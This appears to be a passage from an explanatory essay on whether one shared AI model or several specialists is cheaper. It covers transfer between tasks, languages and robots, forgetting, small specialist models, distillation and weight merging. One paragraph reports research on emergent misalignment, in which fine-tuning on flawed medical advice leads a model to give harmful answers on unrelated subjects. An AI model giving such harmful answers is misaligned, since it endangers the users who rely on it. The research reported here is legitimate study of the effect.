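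Standley and colleagues also found that similar tasks didn't necessarily train better together. Learning which way each surface faces improved the other task in 15 of 16 networks, but the surface task itself usually did worse. With only 5 per cent of the data, the average gain for pairs fell to 2.6 per cent, although many researchers had expected joint training to help most when data are scarce. When the team let a program choose the best set of networks, it picked several rather than one network or five isolated ones, even when limited to half the computation of five full-size specialists. Some of these networks had trained on tasks for which the program then used a different network.

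Later work suggested that the number of tasks matters too. In *Muppet*, Aghajanyan, Gupta and colleagues (2021) took existing pretrained language models and trained them further on about 50 labelled datasets, with 4.8 million examples in all, before fine-tuning them for particular tasks. With fewer than about 15 datasets, this extra stage tended to make the models worse. Beyond that point, performance improved roughly in line with the number of datasets.

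Aghajanyan and colleagues needed special measures to keep the tasks from interfering with each other. They averaged the gradients of many tasks at each training step, and divided each error by its value for blind guessing so that no kind of task dominated. On the usual measure, a model that guesses blindly between two answers has an average error of ln 2, or about 0.7, while one that guesses blindly among 50,000 words has an error of about 10.8. Without rescaling, training on summaries would therefore change the weights much more than training on yes-or-no questions.

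The gains were largest where labelled data were scarce. One model's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another rose from 78.7 to 87.8 per cent on a small test collection, but only from 87.6 to 88.1 per cent on a much larger one. Accuracy sometimes fell, as when a different model dropped from 84.1 to 75.9 per cent at choosing the most sensible ending to a short description. In all these comparisons, the models had the same data on the final task, but the multi-task model had more training, and so used more computation, in total.

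### Languages

Languages are a convenient test of transfer, because the task of predicting the next word stays the same while the material changes. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments on web text, using models with between 10 million and 8 billion weights. They counted text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scored transfer into a target language by

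score = (2d − d′) / d.

Here d is the number of tokens a model needs to reach a certain error when it is trained only on the target language, and d′ is the number another model needs to reach the same error when half its training text is in a second language. If the second language neither helps nor harms, d′ equals 2d and the score is zero.

The average score was negative, at −0.23 for languages that share a script and −0.39 for those that don't. A score of −0.23 means that a two-language model needs about 94 billion tokens, 47 billion of them in the target language, to match the one-language models in this comparison, which were trained on 42 billion. That is about 12 per cent more text in the target language. A developer who wants both languages could train two one-language models on a total of 84 billion tokens.

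These averages are only for models with 2 billion weights. Larger models showed less interference, which suggests that capacity was part of the problem. The published grid covers 1,444 pairs of languages, but the team measured no more than 90 of them directly, all among ten widely used languages. A statistical model estimated the rest from fine-tuning experiments. It predicted held-out pairs well, but those came from the same ten languages. The reported harm between Urdu or Pashto and every other language is therefore much less certain than the results for Spanish and Portuguese, which help each other.

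Longpre and colleagues also estimated how much a developer has to enlarge a model in order to add languages without making any of them worse. Their equation for the error in one language is

error = c + a · m^0.11 / P^α + b · m^(−0.04) / D^β,

where m is the number of languages, P the number of weights and D the number of tokens in that language. The other letters are constants that they estimated from the experiments. The term with P is the error from limited capacity, and it grows as languages are added. The term with D is the error from limited data, and it shrinks slightly, because the languages teach the model something about each other.

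By their estimate, a model that serves four times as many languages equally well needs 1.4 times as many weights and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32 per cent less text per language. Training computation is proportional to the amount of text multiplied by the number of weights, so it rises by a factor of about 3.84, compared with 4 for training four separate models. The single model therefore saves only about 4 per cent of the computation, and the fitted exponents are too uncertain to say with confidence that the saving isn't zero. The larger model also needs roughly 40 per cent more computation to process each word.

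By the formula for Barnett's argument about foundation models, a saving of 4 per cent over four tasks means that the shared part makes up about 5 per cent of the cost of a task, compared with 99.9 per cent in his example. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since Barnett had in mind adapting a finished model to new jobs. Still, the estimate gives little support to the idea that a developer with enough text in every language will save much computation by training one model on all of them.

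But many languages don't have enough text. The collection the team used holds about 2.8 trillion tokens of English and 770 million of Swahili. Nobody can train a good Swahili specialist by buying text that doesn't exist, so the 32 per cent saving in data matters far more for such languages than the computation. A translation service also needs both languages in one model, whatever the transfer score.

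### Text with images, video and code

Different kinds of data have less in common than two languages do. *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023) defines competition between two kinds of data as one model trained on both doing worse than two separate models, each trained on the same amount of its own kind. The paper fits equations to its results and predicts a size beyond which the two kinds would start to help each other.

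That prediction comes partly from the form of the equations. According to the review in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026), the benefit of mixing is a constant in the equations while the competition term changes with scale, so they contain a crossing point by construction. The review also criticises several later experiments in which researchers added plain text to a collection of captioned pictures. This lowered the share of captioned pictures but also gave the model more data, so nobody could tell which change had caused the result.

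*Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) compared a model trained on 520 billion tokens of text with models trained on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of other data. The model that also trained on video did slightly better on one large set of web text. The model that trained on a mixture of video, captioned pictures and recorded actions did slightly worse, and there was some sign of a small loss in how well text skills generalized. The added data therefore did little harm to the models' command of text, but it didn't help much either, considering that it doubled the amount of training data. A text-only model trained on twice as much text would be a stronger comparison.

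The results also depend on how much of the network the tasks share. The experiments in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) combined language with understanding and generating images. Simple tasks helped the other kinds of data, but complex ones competed for capacity, and the competition outweighed the help. Sharing the attention layers, which relate parts of the input to one another, helped. Using separate feed-forward layers, which process each part by itself, reduced the competition. If this holds at larger scale, developers would do best to share some layers and duplicate others, much like the mixtures that a reader of Rohin Shah's summary proposed for AI services.

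Computer code gives a more favourable result, even on a stricter comparison. Including some code in the training data improves a model's reasoning in ordinary language, and *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) puts the best share at 15 to 25 per cent. If the total amount of data stays the same, code replaces text, so the gain can't come just from extra training. But much of the evidence comes from comparing existing models, which differ in many ways besides their share of code. The paper's own tests used small models at an early stage of training.

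Nobody knows quite why code helps models reason. It may be because code is consistent and less ambiguous than prose. For the experiments in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), researchers gave models corresponding exercises in prose and in code, then disrupted individual features of the code, for example by removing the spacing or shuffling the comments. This is a good design because if reasoning gets worse when only the comments change, the program's logic can't be the whole explanation.

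### Robots

Joint training might be expected to help most in robotics, because people have to record demonstrations on real machines, which is slow and expensive. In the Open X-Embodiment project, 21 institutions pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot, covering 527 skills. Researchers used them to train one policy, a network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), the joint policy beat the original method in four of five settings with little local data. Where local data were plentiful, it did not beat a policy trained for the particular robot.

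Extra effective data would produce this pattern. A laboratory with 200 recordings gains a lot from a million made elsewhere, while one with 100,000 gains little because its own recordings already contain most of the useful information in the others. Another joint policy, CrossFormer, was trained on 900,000 recordings of twenty kinds of machine, including arms, wheeled robots and quadcopters. The survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) reports that it matched specialist policies. Its transfer gain was therefore about zero, though replacing twenty specialists with one network may still save its developers considerable work.

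Training one policy for many robots can make some of them perform worse. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) reports on policies for walking robots trained from recordings alone. With expert recordings, the joint policy learned as well as policies trained on one robot each. When many of the recordings were clumsy, the four-legged robots, which supplied the largest share of the data, still gained from joint training, but the two-legged robots, which had few similar machines in the collection, did much worse than when trained alone. A bad recording of a four-legged robot probably teaches a two-legged one very little about how to walk, but it still changes the weights they share.

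The best recent result for transfer between robots shows how hard such results are to interpret. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a policy trained on 6,000 demonstrations by one type of two-armed robot and only 130 by another. The second robot was then tested on four tasks, such as stacking blocks, that nobody had demonstrated on it. It succeeded in 55 per cent of attempts with this policy, and in 7.5 and 12.5 per cent with two variants of it. The reported results suggest only about ten attempts at each task, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be luck.

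However, all the variants learned from both robots, and they differed in how they represented the robots' positions and movements. The comparison shows that a common description of movements is very important for transfer, but it doesn't measure how much a policy gains from the other robot's data in general. Amara and Jonas had a similar problem when they lost days because they measured vibration in different ways.

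*Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026) reports that demonstrations that correspond across robots help a new robot more than simply adding more varied ones, especially when the robots' hands differ. It also notes that a gain from a mixed collection may come from copied movements, from a general plan for the task or just from seeing more varied pictures. *Intelligence Across Embodiments* (2026) proposes varying the robots systematically in simulation to find out how far the gains extend. Until someone does so, it's hard to predict whether a particular new robot will benefit.

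### Do large models converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks grow, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even when one learns from pictures and another from text. If this is true, separate models would duplicate much of each other's training, which favors building a single model. But separate models would also be easier to connect, because they would organize their knowledge in similar ways, and this weakens the case for combining them.

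They tested the idea with 1,024 pictures and their captions. For each picture, an image model finds its ten nearest neighbours, the other pictures it encodes most similarly. A language model does the same with the captions, and the score is the share of neighbours that appear in both lists. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found a score of 0.135 in this setting for one pair of models, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. When they drew the neighbours from 15 million items instead, the score fell to 0.008, or less than one shared neighbour in a hundred.

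In a small collection, an image model and a language model may both match a red sports car with the only other car available. In a large one, the image model can find a car seen from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Two image models continued to agree in the larger collections, so the measure did not cause the disagreement between image and language models. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share broad categories but organize the details differently. They also found that better language models agreed little more with image models than weaker ones did, contrary to the earlier trend.

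Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a different problem that affects scores comparing all the items at once. These scores tend to rise when a network encodes each item with more numbers, even if the two networks have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours networks with many layers. To correct for this, the team shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

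After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one such score, but stayed near 0.85 on the score based on neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, that models increasingly agree about which things are near each other but not about how far apart they are. Koepke and colleagues reply, in effect, that neighbours among only 1,024 items reflect just broad categories. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of score differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

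Similarity can also come from the design of the networks. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion weights and found a similarity of 0.612 after training. Networks with random weights scored 0.864, so in this test training made the models less alike. The remaining similarity was mostly in how the models process their input, and was strongest on problems they got wrong. Gröger and colleagues found this kind of score unreliable without correction, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But they are a good reason to compare trained models with untrained ones before treating any similarity as shared knowledge.

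The newest theoretical work, *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), concludes that the objective and training procedure determine which kinds of agreement separately trained models reliably reach. Two companies that train their models differently therefore can't count on the models being compatible. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) calls for judging representations by how they work in tasks, which is also more useful for estimating costs. To find out whether a drafting model's encoding would reduce the training a translation model needs, we should connect the two and measure the reduction.

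### Weights, agents and owners

The case for one set of weights is strongest when a task has little data of its own and related tasks have plenty, as with Swahili or a small robotics laboratory. It is weakest when a developer has ample data for every task and customers mostly need one task at a time, because the broad model then saves little on training and costs more on every use. The size of the network matters in both cases. The results for code give some support to Ngo's guess that many tasks use the same faculties, while the small saving on languages is closer to Drexler's view. Neither view holds for tasks in general.

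These experiments don't show how many agents to run, since copies of one model can still work from different contexts. They are even weaker evidence about ownership. The 21 institutions in Open X-Embodiment gained from each other's recordings without having to buy one another. Competing manufacturers might be less willing to share, since a rival could use their recordings to build a better robot and nobody can take back what a model has learned. They could sign a contract, merge or pay an outside company to train the model for them all. A large transfer gain would give them a reason to pool their data, but it wouldn't show which of these arrangements is cheapest.

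## Experiments that specialize a broad model

Once a developer has trained a broad model, the training cost is sunk, and the developer must decide where to add the next skill. Training the shared model further may improve its other skills or damage them. Training a separate specialist leaves the shared model unchanged, and the specialist can be small enough to run cheaply, but it has to be good enough at its one task.

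### Ways to add a skill

Suppose the toolmaker's model drafts contracts well but makes mistakes in payment schedules. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects correct schedules and trains the model to reproduce them word by word. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several schedules for the same contract, a program checks whether each one adds up, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Most of the experiments below use a version known as group relative policy optimization, which compares each answer with the others in its group:

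advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation.

If two of eight schedules add up and earn a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct schedule then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training shifts the weights towards whatever produced the correct ones. Nobody has to write example answers, but the method requires a reliable way to check answers, which is available for mathematics, code and puzzles but not for the tone of a translation.

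Either method can change all of the model's weights. The developer can instead freeze them and train an adapter, a small set of add-on weights. In LoRA, a common design, a large table of weights W becomes W + BA, where B and A are two narrow tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, the adapter adds 65,536 weights, or 0.4 per cent as many. Because the original weights don't change, the developer can keep one adapter for payment schedules and another for translation, and load whichever the task needs.

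### What training in one domain does to others

In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train copies of an open language model with 7 billion weights on mathematics, code, logic puzzles or combinations of these. They then gave each copy three mathematics tests, two code tests and two puzzle tests. The table shows average scores in per cent. The code score in the last row is calculated from the other figures in that row.

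| Training data | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles | All seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 67.5 | 9.1 | 31.5 |
| Mathematics | 47.5 | 64.2 | 22.4 | 45.1 |
| Code | 19.2 | 74.0 | 22.6 | 35.8 |
| Puzzles | 29.5 | 71.4 | 62.0 | 50.7 |
| Mathematics and code | 47.2 | 75.1 | 25.3 | 48.9 |
| Mathematics and puzzles | 49.7 | 44.9 | 49.8 | 48.4 |
| Puzzles and code | 32.1 | 74.9 | 55.2 | 50.9 |
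| All three | 49.8 | 73.6 | 49.7 | 56.6 |

The model trained on all three domains has the best overall average. Compared with three specialists, though, it is 2 points better at mathematics, about equal at code and 12 points worse at puzzles. The gain in mathematics is doubtful because one of the three tests has only 30 questions, and two more correct answers on it would account for the whole difference. The most striking loss is in code, where the score fell by 23 points when the model trained on only mathematics and puzzles. Adding code to the training data prevented this loss.

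Some of the apparent transfer probably has little to do with reasoning. Training on code raised the puzzle average from 9.1 to 22.6 per cent, but all of the gain came from one test, on which the score rose from 0.3 to 31.2 per cent. A version of the same model that its developer had already tuned to follow instructions scored 31.5 per cent on that test without reinforcement learning, so the code-trained model may just have learned to answer in the expected form. A change in prompt layout can also lower scores. After Li and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned version on one set of puzzles, it scored 73.2 per cent on a mathematics test when the prompt had the same layout as in training, and 1.8 per cent when it had another.

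Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, did a similar experiment on a model with 4 billion weights, using 5,000 problems each from mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. Training on logic raised the mathematics score by 24 points, almost as much as the 26 points from training on mathematics. Training on mathematics raised the logic score by only 9 points, compared with 77 from training on logic. They guess that the model had already seen a great deal of mathematics in its original training, and that reinforcement learning of almost any kind brought this out. If so, the gain in mathematics from logic training reflects what the broad model already contained more than what logic can teach. It also fits the view that a new skill takes little training to add when the broad model nearly has it.

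The order of training mattered too. A model that learned mathematics and then science scored 83 per cent on mathematics and 41 on science, while one trained in the opposite order scored 78 and 25. Mixing mathematics, science and logic in a single run gave an average of 71.9 per cent, compared with 69.7 for three specialists. The mixed model did 7 points better than the specialist at logic and 2 points worse at mathematics. This is modest support for sharing, but mixed training requires having all the data at the start, and developers usually add skills to an existing model.

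### Forgetting

Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, studied that case by training one model on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing in turn. Its mathematics score fell from 66.5 per cent after the mathematics stage to 57.7 after the next two stages. A short extra round of mathematics training brought it back to 66.0, with little change in the other domains. So forgetting can be repaired with fairly little extra training, if the developer notices it and still has the data.

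The cause was not the one that the example of conflicting gradients in the previous section might suggest. Over the whole model, the gradients for mathematics and question answering were close to perpendicular, meaning that on average neither task pushed against the other. Ding and colleagues write the damage to an earlier task as

damage = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where δ is the later change in the weights, g is the slope of the earlier task's error and H is its curvature, or how quickly that slope changes. When training on the earlier task has finished, g is close to zero and the curvature does most of the harm. Suppose the error curves 100 times more sharply along one weight than along another. Moving the first weight by 0.1 then does 100 times as much damage as moving the second by 0.1, and a small update can be harmful if it happens to fall on the sensitive weight.

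They also looked at which neurons, the individual units in each layer, the domains used. For each pair of domains, they compared the tenth of neurons that training changed most. Of the neurons in either group, fewer than 19 per cent were in both. For the tenth that were most active, the overlap was 52 per cent between mathematics and question answering, and below 30 per cent between creative writing and any other domain. Training on question answering therefore seems to alter neurons that mathematics also relies on.

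The effect of specialization on a model's other skills depends heavily on the training method. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion weights on mathematics in two ways. After supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions from a larger model, its score for following instructions fell from 69 to 42 per cent, and its score for writing code fell from 30 to 22. After reinforcement learning instead, its instruction score was 70 and its coding score had risen to 41. The model trained with reinforcement learning was also better at mathematics. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) likewise found that reinforcement learning does less harm outside mathematics, but it found only limited gains there.

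One possible explanation comes from *RL's Razor* (2025), which found that a model forgot more the further its answers to the new task moved from those the original model would have given, whatever the training method. Reinforcement learning moves the answers less because the model learns from answers it wrote itself. Supervised fine-tuning on the answers that reinforcement learning had arrived at caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Developers can therefore limit forgetting by choosing training answers close to what the model would already say, although this may not be possible for a really new skill.

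### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of flawed answers, such as bad medical advice, can also make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven. They found that fine-tuning shifted the model's internal encodings in similar directions for the narrow training questions and the general test questions. They also tried several training schedules and found no strong case in which the model learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. One plausible reason is that the same weights help make answers careful on every subject, and changing them is easier than learning an exception for medicine.

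Few developers would deliberately train a model on bad advice, but records of real work contain plenty of mistakes, and nobody reads 100,000 training examples. Even harmless data can have some effect. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that when models were fine-tuned on school mathematics problems, their safety and helpfulness scores fell as they moved further from their starting points. Larger models lost less, which is a point in favour of a big shared model.

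When tasks share weights, forgetting and emergent misalignment caused by training on one task can damage the others. If the developer trains a separate copy, the damage is confined to that copy. A medical specialist that can no longer write code does no harm if nobody asks it for code, but one that has learned from bad advice is still dangerous to patients. Separation also reduces the amount of testing. If a shared model does forty jobs, its developer should repeat the tests for all forty after every update, while an update to a specialist requires only one set of tests.

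Separation removes any benefit from sharing, such as the 7 points that the logic specialist missed out on in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Adapters are a good compromise because they keep the common knowledge in one place and the changes separate. One agent could load a different adapter for each part of the toolmaker's contract and still keep its context from the draft to the translation.

### Small specialists against large generalists

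Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* that a specialist can usually be much smaller than the broad model. They work at NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and also publishes small models. Most of an agent program's calls to a language model are narrow and repetitive, such as choosing a tool or filling in a form, and need answers in a fixed format. Belcak and colleagues think a fine-tuned model with fewer than about 10 billion weights can do this work, and that running one with 7 billion is 10 to 30 times cheaper than running one with 70 to 175 billion. They propose recording an agent's calls, grouping similar ones, and fine-tuning a small model for each group on 10,000 to 100,000 examples, while keeping a large model for open conversation and difficult reasoning.

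Belcak and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that a larger model of the same generation understands language better, and so should be better at every task. They reply that fine-tuning can close the gap, and that agent programs split complex problems into steps too simple to need much general understanding. This assumes that the problems split cleanly, which Ngo doubted in the case of AI services. The second objection is that a company running one large model for millions of customers can keep its machines busy, while a specialist's machine may stand idle. They accept that this depends on the case. A specialist that is ten times cheaper at full load loses its whole cost advantage if it is busy less than a tenth of the time.

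The best evidence for their claim would be a fine-tuned specialist that beats a large model at the same job. *Exstill* (2026), a report on a new AI chip, cites one. Zhou and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights to choose among more than ten thousand software tools, and it outperformed a general model with 402 billion. The report is meant to promote the chip, so its writers had a reason to pick a favourable example.

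Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, tested the argument on a home-automation program already in use, which makes five kinds of call to a language model. They ran seven open models on their own machine, the largest with 26 billion weights, and compared them with two Anthropic models that they paid for by the call. The table shows the percentage of cases each model got right.

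| Job | Best local model for the job | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the request (36 cases) | 91.7 | 80.6 | 94.4 |
| Choose the type of action (28) | 96.4 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| Send commands to devices (116) | 95.7 | 93.1 | 99.1 |
| Plan an automation (50) | 88.0 | 82.0 | 84.0 |
| Write its code (50) | 84.0 | 94.0 | 100.0 |

Only code clearly needed a paid model. The local models failed mostly on rules peculiar to this program, and did well where ordinary Python was enough. The table slightly overstates their performance, because the best of seven models was chosen on the same cases used to score them, so its score partly reflects luck. Some small models were also unsafe in ways that don't show up in an average. One with about 2 billion weights switched something on in 87 per cent of the cases where the user asked for a device the house didn't have.

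The team then tried the whole program with real devices. Using Sonnet 5 only for plans and code worked in 39 of 43 cases, the same as using it for everything, and cost 28 per cent as much. Using local models for everything worked in 35. Sending commands to devices, which a medium-sized model did well, had made up most of the cost of using Sonnet 5 for everything, because each of those calls included a list of everything in the house, about 28,000 tokens long.

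Kasnesis and colleagues didn't fine-tune the small models, so specialists might have done better still. But they counted the local models as free, and hardware costs change the comparison a great deal. On the 30 tool-use tasks in *AgentFloor* (2026), GPT-5 and an open model with 26 billion weights each passed about 60 per cent. Each passed task cost about 3.3 cents with GPT-5 and 0.2 cents with the open model on a desktop computer, a fifteenfold saving. On a rented cloud processor, the saving was only threefold.

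A large percentage saving can be worth very little money. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) compares a system built on a medical model with 7 billion weights with two large general models. Over 10,000 cases a year, the small model costs $72 and the others cost $110 and $128. In many places, the saving of $38 to $56 would not pay for an hour of an engineer's time. Cheap general models reduce the saving further. In the medical question tests in *From Small to Large* (2026), the general model DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 86.8 per cent, 1.5 points below the best model, at a seventh of that model's price. Most of the smaller models scored well below human experts, though.

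*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compared a fine-tuned local model with a paid one at making simple decisions. After about 4,000 labelled examples, the local model was at worst 2 points less accurate. The paper concluded that the price per call barely matters below tens of millions of decisions, and that the choice depends instead on whether the data may leave the building, whether each decision has to be open to audit, and how much accuracy the job needs. A letter NVIDIA published about Belcak and colleagues' argument makes a similar point, that many financial companies cannot send customers' data to an outside service at all. A bank in that position may run its own small model even if the large one would be cheaper.

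## Copying knowledge between models by distillation and merging

Kogut and Zander expected know-how that people can't easily write down to be expensive to transfer. In *The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2026) argue that this isn't true of AI, because a trained model contains what they call tacit machine knowledge, which nobody can state as a set of rules but which the model's owner can send anywhere as software. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes and can be sent over a gigabit connection in about two minutes, whereas Amara and Jonas needed 15 working days to learn each other's methods. Copying a model's weights is much easier than working out what rules they follow, so a model's knowledge is easiest to transfer in its tacit form.

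Their main example is NotCo, a company that makes plant-based food. Its AI system, Giuseppe, once proposed a milk substitute containing dill, and the milk came out green. Chefs and food scientists tasted and corrected its proposals, and their judgements went back into the system. Giuseppe eventually helped them find a successful combination of pineapple and cabbage. NotCo now offers Giuseppe to other companies, and in 2025 it announced a partnership with the chocolate maker Barry Callebaut. Other companies can therefore use what the system learned from the chefs' corrections without the chefs having to work there.

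Chatterji and colleagues stress that a transferred model lacks the recipient's context, so chocolate experts would still have to taste and revise what Giuseppe proposes. The cost of transfer therefore includes adapting the model as well as copying it, and only the copying is nearly free. Chatterji and colleagues give no figures for the cost of adaptation. Chatterji is also chief economist of OpenAI, which sells access to models, although the company did not support the work.

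Copying a model's weights transfers all of its knowledge, and the copy takes as much compute to run as the original. To give a small drafting model only a large model's skill in legal Spanish, a developer needs distillation or merging. Both permanently change the receiving model, whereas exchanging internal states during a task does not.

### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Ordinary training tells the student only which token actually came next, while distillation can give it the teacher's probability for every possible next token. The loss for one token is

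loss = −(p₁ ln q₁ + p₂ ln q₂ + p₃ ln q₃ + …),

where the p's are the teacher's probabilities and the q's are the student's.

Suppose the next word in the toolmaker's Spanish contract should translate "consideration", and only three words are possible. The last two columns show how strongly one training step pushes the student's score for each word up or down. The network then converts these scores into probabilities.

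| Word | Teacher | Student | Push from distillation | Push from ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *contraprestación* | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| *causa* | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| *consideración* | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The loss is 0.89 here and would fall to its minimum of 0.80 if the student matched the teacher. Ordinary training on this example counts both other words as simply wrong, while distillation trains the student to make *causa* twice as likely as *consideración*. That ratio is useful because *causa* is a related idea in Spanish contract law and *consideración* is a mistranslation. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) mentions this information about wrong answers as one explanation of why distillation works, though researchers don't agree on the reason. Some developers divide the scores by a number called the temperature to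 raise the probabilities of the less likely answers. A temperature of 2 would change the teacher's probabilities to 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. Busbridge and colleagues got their best students with a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

If the teacher writes all the training text, the student doesn't learn how to continue after its own mistakes. For example, a small model that puts a price rise in the wrong year must then continue a schedule that the teacher would never have written. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores every token. The penalty for a token is ln q − ln p, so in the example the penalty is 0.69 for *consideración* and −0.34 for *contraprestación*.

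In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a student model answered a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as if it were plain arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher model penalized the words where the reasoning went wrong, but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them. Reinforcement learning would only have marked the whole attempt as wrong.

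### What distillation costs

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares these two methods. Both started from the same model with 8 billion weights, which had already learned from text written by a teacher model.

| Training | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Code (LiveCodeBench) | Hours of processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0 | 42.0 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
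| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation did better with a tenth of the computation. The mathematics test has only 30 questions, but the results on code and on four other tests are similar. However, the comparison assumes that a teacher already exists. A company without one would have to train it first, perhaps with the same reinforcement learning that used so much more computation in the table.

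Thinking Machines Lab repeated the experiment with a student that had learned from 400,000 examples written by a teacher and scored 60 per cent on the same mathematics test. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70. The company estimates that reaching 70 with more teacher-written text would have taken about 2 million examples, and 9 times as much computation as on-policy distillation if the examples already existed or 30 times as much if the teacher still had to write them. It extrapolated the amount of computation from smaller runs and did not measure it. The company also sells a service for training models, and its teacher was a finished version of the student's own base model, so the two models were closely related.

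Busbridge and colleagues varied the size and training of both models, in experiments with up to 12.6 billion weights and 512 billion tokens, and divided the cost into three parts:

cost = 3·s·D + t·D + 3·t·E.

s and t are the compute needed to run the student and the teacher on one token, D is the number of tokens the student trains on, and E is the number the teacher trained on. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as running the model on it. The terms are the compute for training the student, running the teacher to grade the text, and training the teacher.

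Suppose that the teacher takes 10 times as much compute to run as the student and trained on 1,000 billion tokens, and that the student needs 100 billion. If one unit is the compute needed to run the student on a billion tokens, then training the student takes 300 units, having the teacher grade the student's tokens takes 1,000, and training the teacher takes 30,000. Suppose also that an equally good student without a teacher would need 1,000 billion tokens, or 3,000 units. Once the teacher is trained, distillation saves 1,700 units per student, so the total savings exceed the compute used to train the teacher with the eighteenth student. If the developer stores the teacher's probabilities and reuses them, this happens with the twelfth.

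This is why Busbridge and colleagues advise against training a teacher just to distill one student. In their calculations, the best student was always worse than a model trained directly with the same total computation. Distillation makes sense if the teacher already exists, has other uses or will teach many students. A company with a good general model and dozens of narrow tasks easily meets these conditions. Even then, a student trained in the ordinary way does at least as well if there is enough data.

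Distillation can also combine several specialized models into one. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), NVIDIA trained its Nemotron 3 Ultra model with more than ten specialized teachers, each grading the student's writing in its own field. A developer can therefore train separate models first, as Drexler suggested, and later put their skills into one set of weights, as Ngo expected. The choice between one model and several is thus less permanent than either of them assumed.

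### Adding weights together

A developer who has fine-tuned two copies of the same model can also combine them by arithmetic. Subtracting the base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned copy gives a task vector, the list of changes that fine-tuning made. The merged model is

merged = base + (A − base) + (B − base).

Suppose the base model has two weights, (2.0, 1.0). Fine-tuning on payment schedules changes them to (2.6, 1.1), and fine-tuning another copy on translation changes them to (1.9, 1.5). The task vectors are (0.6, 0.1) and (−0.1, 0.5). Their sum is (0.5, 0.6), and adding that to the base weights gives merged weights of (2.5, 1.6). The merged model keeps each specialist's largest change almost in full. Merging takes only a few additions per weight, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than one of the specialists.

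The tasks interfere if their changes conflict. If translation needed to change the first weight by −0.6 instead of −0.1, the two changes would cancel and leave the weight at 2.0, which suits neither task. The second weight poses a less obvious problem. Schedule training barely changed it, perhaps because schedules don't depend on it, or because they depend on it heavily and 1.1 was already right. In the latter case, raising it to 1.6 could ruin the schedules, just as small changes to sensitive weights did most of the harm in Ding and colleagues' experiment on forgetting. The task vectors look the same in both cases, so developers often add only a fraction of each vector and test the merged model on every task.

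Merging also requires models that started from the same trained model, because two networks can do the same job with different neurons. For example, a layer in one network might have a first neuron that responds to prices, with weights (1, 0), and a second that responds to dates, with weights (0, 1). In a network trained from another random start, the order may be reversed. Averaging the two networks gives both neurons the weights (0.5, 0.5), so each responds equally to prices and dates. Fine-tuned copies of one model usually keep their neurons in the same roles.

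Two companies that trained their models separately therefore usually can't merge them this way, and if the models have different numbers of weights, the addition isn't defined. The companies can still use distillation, which compares only the models' outputs.

### What the student misses

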